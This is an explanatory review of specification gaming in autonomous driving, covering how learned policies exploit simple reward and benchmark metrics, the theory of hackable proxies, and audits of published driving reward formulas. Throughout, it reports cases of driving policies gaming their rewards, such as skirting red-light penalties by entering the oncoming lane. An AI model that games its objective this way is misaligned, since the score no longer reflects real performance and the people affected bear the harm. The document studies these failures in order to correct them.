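# Specification gaming in autonomous driving: how driving policies exploit simple road metrics

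## What it means for a driving system to exploit a metric

Developers of automated cars increasingly use numerical scores to train and select their driving software. A score covers a few things that a computer can measure, such as distance driven, collisions and harsh braking, and leaves out much of what people mean by driving well. Training that raises the score can therefore produce driving that nobody wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, and have found it in driving simulators as well as in video games and robotics.

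For example, a simulated car might have to leave a motorway at a busy exit where fifteen cars are queuing. Its score rises with its own progress along the route and falls with its own collisions, hard braking and swerving. The car drives past the whole queue in the neighbouring lane, slows down near the front and moves into the first gap, braking gently and hitting nobody. The driver behind has to brake, and everyone further back waits a little longer. Neither effect is included in the score, so the car scores higher than one that joined the back of the queue.

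The exit is an invented example, but published studies describe similar behaviour. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated dense traffic at places such as tollgates and parking lots in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*. They warn that vehicles which each maximise only their own reward become aggressive and egocentric, at the expense of the traffic as a whole. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) describes a similar case with two cars. A "selfish" simulated car accelerates and merges into a small gap, making the human driver brake, while a car that gives enough weight to the human's inconvenience slows down and merges behind.

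### Policies, metrics and rewards

A driving policy is the learned function that turns what the car senses into steering and pedal commands, or into a path for the next few seconds (in which case it is usually called a planner). *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy more generally as a function that maps each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions.

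A metric is a formula that assigns a number, G(τ), to a drive τ. A policy's quality under that metric is the average of G(τ) over the drives it produces. A reward is the number that a learning algorithm maximises. It is usually given in small amounts at every time step, and G(τ) is their sum. In driving research, the same formula often serves as both metric and reward. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmark scores, which began as a way to compare planners, are now also used as training rewards.

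Nobody can measure good driving in full. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, lawfulness, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and various effects on people outside the car, and they don't claim that the list is complete. Metrics therefore rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins that can differ greatly from what they represent. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined the comfort metric of Bench2Drive, a widely used driving benchmark, and found that it had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a vehicle spent standing still. Measuring comfort over distance driven instead reduced the correlation to 0.06.

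### Training and testing

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of human or expert driving. For each recorded moment, the algorithm adjusts the policy to give the driver's action a high probability, but it does not score the drive as a whole.

Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The policy acts in a simulator, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely next time. The reward can be as simple as the one Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, which was +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 for everything else. They note that a car with only such a goal may well learn to reach it in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Their cars trained by self-play, in which the other road users in the simulator are copies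 of the same policy. Self-play generates experience very quickly. Gigaflow, the simulator behind *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), produces 42 years of driving per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and its policy was trained without human driving data.

Tests are either open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test scores one plan made from a recorded scene. NAVSIM, a benchmark used throughout this literature, works roughly this way. According to *S2Planner* (2026), the planner proposes a single four-second path, a controller steers the simulated car along it, and the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In a closed-loop test, the policy must plan again as the car moves and the scene changes. In one simulator that Zhu and colleagues used, this happens every half second. The other drivers do not necessarily react in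 a closed-loop test, since many simulators can run with either reactive or recorded traffic.

The difference matters in the example of the exit queue. Passing fifteen cars and merging takes longer than four seconds, so no single NAVSIM plan would contain the whole manoeuvre. And because the traffic is recorded, the driver who should have braked for the merging car would carry on as if it were not there.

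### Why developers optimise a score at all

Copying good drivers is an alternative to optimizing an exploitable score, but it is limited by what the recordings contain. Careful drivers seldom get into near-collisions, so even a large collection of their driving has few examples of how to get out of one. Small errors make this worse, because each error carries the car a little further from the recorded situations, and the next decision starts from there. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation that imitation falls behind hand-written rules in planning because the policy learns in open loop, from single recorded moments, but must then drive in closed loop.

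Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much data imitation needs by having versions of an imitation model called SMART drive among replayed human traffic. The version trained on ten minutes of human driving caused a collision in 25% of scenes, the version trained on 30 hours in 3.3%, and the version trained on 52 days in 1.6%. A policy trained by plain self-play, with no human data, caused collisions in 2.1% of scenes. The scenes were random nine-second samples, so these figures give little direct evidence about the rarest dangers. They do show why a developer would want experience that doesn't have to come from human drivers. A simulator can stage a thousand near-collisions in an afternoon, but the policy then needs a reward that scores its responses. Many developers, including Waymo's researchers, combine imitation with learning from rewards.

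### Telling gaming apart from other failures

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its standard example is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down. Knox and colleagues dislike the terms "gaming" and "hacking" because they think these words put the blame on the learner for correctly optimising a flawed formula. The objection is fair, and neither term should be taken to mean that a car intends to cheat.

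*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives a clear example from the University of Tartu, where driving policies were trained by self-play on a map of the city. In the simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car is penalised for crossing the line while it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to swing into that lane, go around the end of the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty.

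That trick explains only some of the policy's red-light violations. The researchers ran the policy in CARLA, a standard driving simulator, inspected 110 violations by hand, and attributed about 16% to the trick. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the policy's training did not. Treating every violation as gaming would therefore overstate the amount of gaming about sixfold.

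Knox and colleagues propose a way to check. Take the drive that contains the bad behaviour, change it as little as possible so that the behaviour disappears, and compute the score of both. If the original scores higher, the metric probably has a loophole. At the red light, the corrected drive waits behind the line. It avoids the penalty too, but it collects its progress later. (The Tartu reward also has small terms for lane position and direction, so one would have to do the sum to be sure.)

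This check shows that some failures are not exploits, because better driving would have scored higher. In an early version of the Tartu simulator, the cars struggled to stay aligned with the road because they could steer only at sharp angles. Driving straighter would have raised their score, and adding finer steering angles fixed the problem. The same policies later stopped halfway through tight turns in CARLA, although they had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were unfamiliar, because the policies had trained only on the map of Tartu. Finishing the turns would also have scored higher, since a stopped car reaches no waypoints. The check can't distinguish a car that is unable to drive better from a policy that lacks experience. Telling them apart requires changing the controls or the training data and seeing which helps.

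The check is less reliable for breaches that a policy copied from human drivers. If many drivers in the recordings roll slowly through stop signs, a policy trained by imitation will do the same. A full stop would take a few more seconds, so the corrected drive scores lower on a progress metric and the check reports a loophole, even though the policy never trained on that metric and the metric cannot have caused the behaviour. The check also requires knowing which metric was used in training, which people outside the company often cannot find out. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) repeats a second-hand story of a Waymo taxi that slowed at an intersection without quite stopping. The car may have picked that up from human drivers, from a reward for progress, or from Waymo's stated effort to make its cars more "confidently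 assertive".

Some behavior that looks like gaming is a trade-off that the designers chose. In CaRL, the system of Jaeger and colleagues, a car that exceeds the speed limit earns less for its progress, while a collision ends the drive and all further reward, so speeding up to escape a crash earns more reward overall. The corrected drive, which respects the limit and gets hit, scores lower, as it would in a case of gaming, but the designers wanted this. The Tartu group made a similar choice about stop signs. Their map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and yield signs are much more common in the city, so the group set no penalty for driving over either. Of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched in CARLA, 62% happened with nobody there to yield to, which is roughly what the group had accepted. In 24%, the car did yield, but stopped before or after the sign. The group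 had not accepted the remaining 14%, in which the car drove on and created danger.

The check has its own weakness, because whether the "corrected" drive scores lower depends on how well the policy drives the rest of the route. Another case from Jaeger and colleagues shows this. Under an older reward, Roach, a car earns points for matching the speed that a hand-written rule recommends, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time, and some policies learned to sit through the green phase and wait for the next red. Many training runs eventually stopped doing this, which suggests that driving on scored better once the car could do it competently. A half-trained policy that set off at green might well have crashed at the next bend and scored lower than if it had waited.

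Zhu and colleagues ran something close to the check under controlled conditions. They compared 42 pairs of NAVSIM plans. Both plans in a pair had the same speeds, but one followed the route and the other was shifted sideways into oncoming lanes. The wrong-way plans covered 8.8 metres against the traffic direction on average, yet the benchmark's main score differed by only about 0.00002. The score does not reward driving on the wrong side, but it also does not penalize a policy that gains something else by doing so.

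### Safety, law and convention

"Driving badly" can mean at least three things, and a metric may cover one and miss the others. A car can endanger people through collisions and near-collisions, break traffic law, or violate road conventions. These conventions are the expectations that drivers share about each other's behaviour, such as queueing for an exit, whether or not a law requires it. The car at the exit may be driving safely and, depending on the markings, legally, but it violates convention. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) notes that people commonly see drivers who cut others off as reckless or discourteous.

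The Tartu policies show that cars can avoid collisions without following right-of-way rules. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned a way for the cars to avoid each other that seems to have depended very little on the yield lines. A human driver who relied on those lines would not have known what to expect from the other car.

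Sometimes the standards conflict, and no policy can satisfy all of them. When a lorry stops to unload on a street with a double line down the middle, the law forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic. Human drivers go around, and according to the Wall Street Journal, Waymo's cars now do too. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a similar case at a junction, where an experienced driver crosses a solid white line to get past a car waiting to turn left. They also describe the reverse, an automated car that puzzles the people behind it by waiting a full three seconds at every stop sign. They note that in congested traffic, the law forbids a collision during a lane change but doesn't specify who should make room for whom. They say automated cars should not break the law to fit in. But a metric that penalised every crossing of a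 solid line would leave a car stuck behind the lorry, and removing the penalty would also permit crossings with no such justification.

A surprising way to earn a high score is therefore not always a fault. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, astonishing human experts. Both were unexpected ways to satisfy an objective, and they say that no objective method separates welcome solutions from unwelcome ones. The same problem arises with queues on the road. Where a lane closes for roadworks, many road authorities ask drivers to use both lanes to the end and take turns at the merge. A car that drives past a long line there and moves in at its head may follow the same path at the same speed, and earn the same score, as the car that jumped the queue at the exit. Telling the two apart requires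 knowing the purpose of the merge, which the score does not include.

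## Theory: why an incomplete metric can reward bad driving

The car at the exit scored well because its metric left something out, and other simple metrics will probably have the same problem. Good driving has many attributes, and a simple metric scores only a few of them. Improving one attribute often makes another worse. A strong optimiser, meaning a learning algorithm or search procedure that is good at finding high-scoring behaviour, will therefore sacrifice unscored attributes to raise the score.

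### How well the premises hold

Driving has many attributes, and after listing them, somebody still has to measure each one and combine them into a single number. Knox and colleagues point out that passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents would weigh the attributes differently, and that the right weights may change from one region to another even for the same car.

Official statistics leave out as much as training rewards do. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the distance their cars drive between occasions when the automated mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. This figure includes only distance and a count of one kind of bad event. An attribute that a metric omits can get much worse without changing the result, so omitting it effectively gives it a value of zero.

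Improving one attribute of driving does not always worsen another. Braking early for a red light makes the ride smoother, saves fuel and lowers the risk of being hit from behind, while adding little time to the trip. Trade-offs are also not faults in themselves. Knox and colleagues give the example of a metric that counts both fuel and collisions. If the weights are right, saving fuel will hardly affect collisions, because a crash costs so much more than the fuel, and any trade-off that does occur will make the drive better overall.

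A metric can reward bad driving when it gives no weight to an attribute that gets worse, or when it rewards something that nobody values for its own sake. A penalty for changing lanes has the second problem, because staying in lane usually goes with calm driving, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for a small model that even a slight reward of this kind can make the highest-scoring policy neglect the actual goal. In one version, the reward for waiting at an intermediate step is a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. If an agent that reaches the goal must then spend a very long time getting back, the highest-scoring policy is to stay at the intermediate step forever.

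An optimiser may or may not sacrifice the unscored attributes, depending on how it searches and where it starts. The theorems below mostly do not settle whether it will.

### The exit queue in numbers

Suppose queueing takes 90 seconds longer than cutting in at the front, each second saved is worth 1 point, and cutting in adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of a crash. If the crash penalty is P points, cutting in gains 90 points but loses an average of P/100,000 points. Queueing therefore scores higher only if P is more than 9 million. Knox and colleagues use this kind of calculation to find the level of risk at which a formula gives a safe choice and a gamble the same value.

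At a point per second, a crash penalty of nine million points equals 2,500 hours of delay. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, the penalty is equivalent to $50,000, which is far too little for a death and far too much for a scrape at walking pace. A designer who valued the scrape at $5,000 would set its penalty at 900,000 points. The risk would then subtract only 9 points on average, and cutting in would still come out 81 points ahead.

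Raising the penalty to 9 million would also change how the car drives in other situations. It would wait up to nine seconds at a junction to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of a crash. Early in training, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred would lose an average of 90,000 points per trip, equivalent to a 25-hour delay, and would probably score higher by staying parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that heavy collision penalties can teach a car not to move, but they think a good starting policy, or a penalty that grows during training, can avoid this.

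The required penalty also rises as the car gets better at cutting in. If the added crash risk falls to one in a million, the penalty has to exceed 90 million points, and if the risk falls to zero, no penalty is large enough. A crash penalty discourages queue-jumping only insofar as it causes crashes, but the people in the queue mainly object to waiting longer.

Scoring the other drivers' wait would work much better. If fifteen cars take 90 seconds to clear the exit, one leaves every six seconds. A car that cuts in at the front delays each of the fifteen by six seconds, so together they lose the 90 seconds it gained. Under a score that counted everyone's time equally, queueing and cutting in would tie on time, and even a small crash penalty would favour queueing. A direct penalty of slightly more than 90 points for jumping the queue would also be enough, but it is hard to write a rule that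 distinguishes a queue-jumper from a car merging in turn at roadworks.

### What a score cannot respond to

The exit queue is a case of a more general weakness, which Zhu and colleagues express with derivatives. Let D be some measured behaviour, such as how hard the car brakes. The metric first turns D into a subscore c, and then combines all the subscores into the final score S. The effect of a small change in D, with everything else held fixed, is a product of two derivatives:

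∂S/∂D = (∂S/∂c) × (dc/dD)

The first factor measures how much the final score changes when the subscore changes. It is zero when the metric omits the behaviour or gives it no weight. For example, NAVSIM's main score gives driving direction a weight of zero, so the factor is zero for the wrong-way plans that Zhu and colleagues tested. The factor can also be zero for a behaviour that the metric does include. Some metrics multiply their subscores, so a collision sets the whole score to zero and no other behaviour in that drive can change it.

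The second factor measures how much the subscore changes when the behaviour changes. It is zero wherever the subscore only checks a threshold. Suppose a comfort term equals 1 if braking stays below 4 m/s² and 0 otherwise. Stops at 1 m/s² and at 3.9 m/s² earn the same comfort score, although passengers would notice the difference. If harder braking saves time, optimisation favours braking almost at the limit.

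A zero derivative creates no incentive either way, so the incentive to cut in at the exit comes entirely from the 90 points for time saved. The equation also holds everything else fixed, but a real change in driving usually affects other things too. Driving on the wrong side of a busy road, for example, makes a collision more likely, which may lower the score even though the score does not measure direction of travel.

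### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

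In the regressional variant, the score equals true quality plus random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. A team that tests 1,000 planners and keeps the top scorer should expect it to drive somewhat worse than its score suggests. This happens with any inexact metric, but how much it matters depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. But if very large errors are common enough relative to very large differences in quality, a higher score among the top scores goes with lower quality. A simulator bug that adds thousands of points would be such an error.

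The extremal variant occurs when optimisation leads to situations where the score no longer tracks quality as it usually does. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give an example in *Correlated Proxies*, using a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among many human-driven ones. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so it looks like a reasonable proxy. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked a motorway on-ramp. This raised the average because the main road flowed freely, but the cars on the ramp could not get on. Measured by total commute time, the result was about 25 times worse than human-like driving. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

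The causal variant occurs when an action changes the measurement without changing what it was supposed to indicate. For example, a car can improve its comfort score by standing still, but this doesn't give its passengers a smoother journey. The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims. For example, a company that wanted to report more miles per disengagement could tell its safety drivers to take over less often, even though some of those interventions would have prevented crashes.

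### What the theorems prove

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ improves the score but makes the driving worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

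One driver stays parked, another queues at the exit, and a third cuts in. Their true values are 0, 10 and 9, but a proxy that ignores queueing gives them 0, 10 and 10. The proxy misses the difference between queueing and cutting in, but it doesn't reverse the order of any two drivers, so it is unhackable on these three policies. A fourth driver, who stays parked on a random 5% of days and queues on the rest, scores 9.5 on both the true reward and the proxy. The proxy ranks this driver below the one who always cuts in, at 9.5 against 10, while the true reward ranks this driver higher, at 9.5 against 9. Adding this one randomized policy therefore makes the proxy hackable.

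The main theorem shows that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with some probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.) This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour will always raise one and lower the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

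Skalse and colleagues stated that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a missing condition. The original claim fails, for instance, when the set has only two policies and one is truly better, because any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on a single line. All these results assume finitely many situations and actions, which real driving does not have.

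*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the continued optimisation of an incomplete proxy. A person cares about L attributes, the proxy covers fewer than L, and all the attributes draw on a shared limited resource. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it would free some of the resource to raise a scored one, so the optimiser could not have finished.

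The following illustration uses the resource limit from the paper's example, which caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. No attribute can be negative. The true value is the sum of all four attributes, but the score counts only progress and comfort.

| Stage | Progress | Comfort | Courtesy | Lawfulness | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
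| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As an overly cautious driving policy gives up courtesy to make more progress, its score keeps rising, but its driving improves only at first and eventually becomes worse than it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the true value can fall below any given level, but this requires stronger assumptions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unscored attribute must be able to fall very low. Driving probably does not meet the second condition, because a car can jump only a limited number of queues, and many driving scores have a maximum beyond which more progress adds nothing. The milder conclusion, that the optimiser neglects what the score omits, seems safer to apply to driving. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated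 Research Systems* (2026) reports a separate proof of a similar result by Wang and Huang.

In the model, an incomplete proxy can also help under some conditions. If the unscored attributes stay constant and the proxy values the scored ones correctly, every increase in score is a real improvement. The same holds for small changes if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and the optimiser wastes nothing.

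*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls when a policy is trained on a proxy. Each possible policy is a point inside a solid with flat faces, and its position represents how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward is a direction in this space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only slide along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. In driving, learning to stay on the road and avoid crashes would improve nearly any reasonable measure. Once a car does both well, much of any further gain in the proxy may have to come from manoeuvres like cutting in.

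They tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of their experiments, so the drop was common but not inevitable. That rate may not apply to driving, where engineers choose the proxies deliberately and the worlds are far larger. Stopping early prevented the drop every time, given a correct limit on the angle between the two rewards, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

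### Why a training run may miss the exploit

These results show that bad driving can score well, but not that a particular training run will produce it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, including pairs that no algorithm would encounter. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to determine whether the trained policy performs well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between score and quality among all possible policies from the gap an optimiser actually reaches, which also depends on its search method and budget.

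Limited search can therefore keep a policy from learning to exploit a bad metric. A policy discovers queue-jumping only if it passes the queue, slows down, finds a gap and merges, in that order. Its early attempts may well end in crashes, and it may learn to stay in line before it performs the manoeuvre well enough to score higher. This protection is weakest for developers who can simulate decades of driving in an hour.

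A good starting policy can also help, as long as training does not move too far from it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward must improve. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward while the starting policy drives, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

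true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the driving may have become worse. The theorem applies only if the starting policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy might do. It is also hard to use in practice, because calculating r requires measuring the true reward.

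A score can also discourage bad driving that it doesn't measure, if that driving is correlated with something it does measure. A collision penalty, for example, discourages driving on the wrong side of the road wherever there is oncoming traffic to hit. NoRD, one of the planners that Zhu and colleagues examined, got better at keeping to the correct direction after training on a score that ignored direction. It had started from a weak imitation policy with plenty of room to improve, which fits the geometric picture of a policy that has not yet reached a face of the solid. In the exit example, the score discourages cutting in only through the 1-in-100,000 risk of a crash, which isn't enough to keep the car in the queue unless the crash penalty exceeds 9 million points.

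## Audits of published reward and scoring formulas

Anyone with a reward formula can calculate how it would score different drives before any car trains on it. Knox and colleagues did this for driving research in an audit first posted in 2021. They collected 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, its time steps and the conditions that ended a drive, so they had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

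The audit has eight checks. In the final version of the paper, failing any of the first five counts as a flaw, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the formula reward a way of driving, without safeguards? | 13 of 19 papers rewarded or penalised ways of driving, and none of the 8 studied closely described a safeguard |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 formulas scored a crash above staying parked |
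| How much crash risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenage driver poses |
| Do trained cars exploit a loophole? | One mild case, no blatant ones |
| Does it omit something people care about? | All 10 omitted at least one attribute |
| Does it count anything twice? | No figure given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
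| Does the paper leave the problem partly undescribed? | 9 of 10 did |

The result on omissions depends on a list of attributes that Knox and colleagues drew up themselves, a process they call highly subjective. Readers can repeat the arithmetic behind the second and third checks.

### A crash compared with staying parked

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, so a formula that scores the crash higher has a flaw.

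The 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator uses a reward formula that gives a car 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed it gains. The formula deducts 2 points when the car moves fully onto the pavement, 2 when it moves fully into the opposite lane, and 0.00002 when a collision wrecks it completely. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, moves fully into the opposite lane and crashes halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 points, or about 501. A parked car earns 0, and a car that finishes at 60 km/h without penalties earns 1,003.

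The penalty for totally destroying the car therefore equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash still halves the score because it ends the drive, so a policy that can reliably finish scores higher by not crashing. The formula fails when the car is likely to crash if it sets off, because staying parked would then be sensible but scores lower than even a certain crash.

In the formula as Knox and colleagues record it, the deduction for the opposite lane depends on the change in how much of the car is over the line. The car loses 2 points when it crosses and gets them back when it returns, so it could drive most of the route on the wrong side and move back at the end with no net deduction.

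Nine of the ten formulas allowed a comparison between the crash and a parked car; collisions could not happen in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher than the parked car, or six of eight without the formula from a car-racing video game, where a crash harms nobody.

Under a 2019 formula by Jianyu Chen and colleagues, a car stuck behind an obstacle it cannot pass can score higher by driving into it than by waiting. A collision loses the car ten points, while standing still loses one point per second, or up to 50 points by the end of the 50-second time limit.

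### How much risk a formula accepts

The two formulas that passed the comparison still favoured driving over staying parked at some level of risk. To find that level, Knox and colleagues added a third drive, one that reaches its destination. Suppose that a car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving and staying parked have the same average score:

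G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

In a 2018 formula by Isele and colleagues, for a car that has to cross a junction, waiting until time runs out scores −1, crossing scores 0.8, and crashing midway scores −10.1. Solving for p gives 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. A second formula converts this into distance:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

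The 0.5 is the half of the route the car covers before it crashes. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the result is 0.11 km per crash. A car that crashes less often than that scores higher by driving than by staying put.

The stricter of the two formulas, from a system called LeTS-Drive, comes out at 1.02 km per crash. (The appendix prints −515.71 as the score of a LeTS-Drive crash. The formula actually gives about −2,342, and the published 1.02 km follows from that figure.)

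To estimate a drunk teenager's crash rate, Knox and colleagues multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes among American 16- and 17-year-olds by 37, the estimated increase in risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often would still be acceptable under LeTS-Drive's formula.

The comparison is not exact. Many minor bumps are never reported to police, whereas a simulator can register every contact, and a junction is riskier per kilometre than an average road. Knox and colleagues also summed the points without discounting, although nearly all the papers trained with a discount factor, which makes later points count for less.

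The time limit also affects how often a policy can crash and still outscore staying put. Isele and colleagues allowed 20 seconds where the car had a clear view and 60 where something blocked it. Under the longer limit, the score for staying put falls from −1 to −3. Crossing can then score higher than staying put even with a crash for about every two successful crossings, instead of every five, although a crash is no less harmful.

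These objections make the exact figures doubtful, but they would have to account for a factor of at least 2,000. The junction formula would need a crash penalty of roughly 180,000 points, instead of 10, to match the drunk teenager.

### Rewards for how a car drives

Most of the formulas rewarded or penalised how a car drove as well as what the drive achieved. Designers add these hints, called reward shaping, because a car that earns points only at its destination may crash thousands of times before it earns any. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and thought two more arguably did. Some formulas penalised a car for leaving the centre of its lane, changing lanes or steering anywhere but straight ahead, and one penalised it for having its turn signal on.

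There is a safe way to give such hints, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the situation after the step and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the additions over a whole drive come to the last potential minus the first. A car that drives in a circle gains nothing from them, and the best policy without the hints is still the best with them. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of them separated the hints from the true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

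Another audited formula, from *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), can reward a car for driving more slowly. Knox and colleagues calculate that a successful 1 km drive at 60 km/h earns about 550 points. Of these, 100 are for arriving and 450 come from a term that rewards distance from other vehicles, which gives 7.5 points per second on an empty road. The car chooses its own target speed, so it could drive at 30 km/h, take a minute longer, and collect 900 points from that term, raising its total to about 1,000.

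Shaping can also give the lesser of two dangers the larger penalty. A 2018 system called CIRL lost 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for every tenth of a second that it overlapped the opposite lane. A one-second swerve into that lane to avoid a pedestrian therefore drew ten times the penalty for hitting one. A collision also ended the drive, and with it the points for speed, so the formula as a whole did not necessarily favour hitting the pedestrian.

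### What trial and error removes

Knox and colleagues give one example of a learned loophole in the driving papers, the racing game. Its designers admitted that the car "will always try to remain in the track center", which their formula rewarded even though it is not the fastest way round a bend. Knox and colleagues found nothing as blatant as the cases in other reinforcement learning research, where policies have learned to move in circles and collect the same progress reward repeatedly.

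Knox and colleagues suspect that the designers had already removed the obvious loopholes. All eight teams that described their process had repeatedly trained a car on a formula, watched the result and adjusted the formula until they were satisfied. They would have noticed a car that drove in circles but might have missed a less conspicuous failure, which matters for detecting such failures in cars that drive well.

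Tuning of this kind also fits the formula to one learning algorithm, one set of scenes and one length of training. Knox and colleagues think designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a formula. If so, they approved the formula after testing it on policies that were less optimised than the ones they published. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward sometimes rose before it fell, which suggests why a short trial may look better than the full run.

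### Later reviews of driving rewards

Some of the audited formulas are almost a decade old, and newer reviews have not repeated the calculations. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the formulas added the terms together without giving safety priority. Nine left out comfort, and none adapted to the driving context, such as the weather or road type.

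They also criticise individual terms. The simplest safety term gives the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and none for a near miss. Two formulas penalised hard braking, which is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Where progress meant speed or distance travelled, a car could earn reward while driving away from its destination.

The review is only partly independent of the earlier audit, because at least five of the ten formulas that Knox and colleagues studied closely also appear in it. It still suggests that the same habits continued into newer work. Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating a driving reward except the eight checks, and they consider it impractical to look for unintended incentives by hand in a task as complex as driving.

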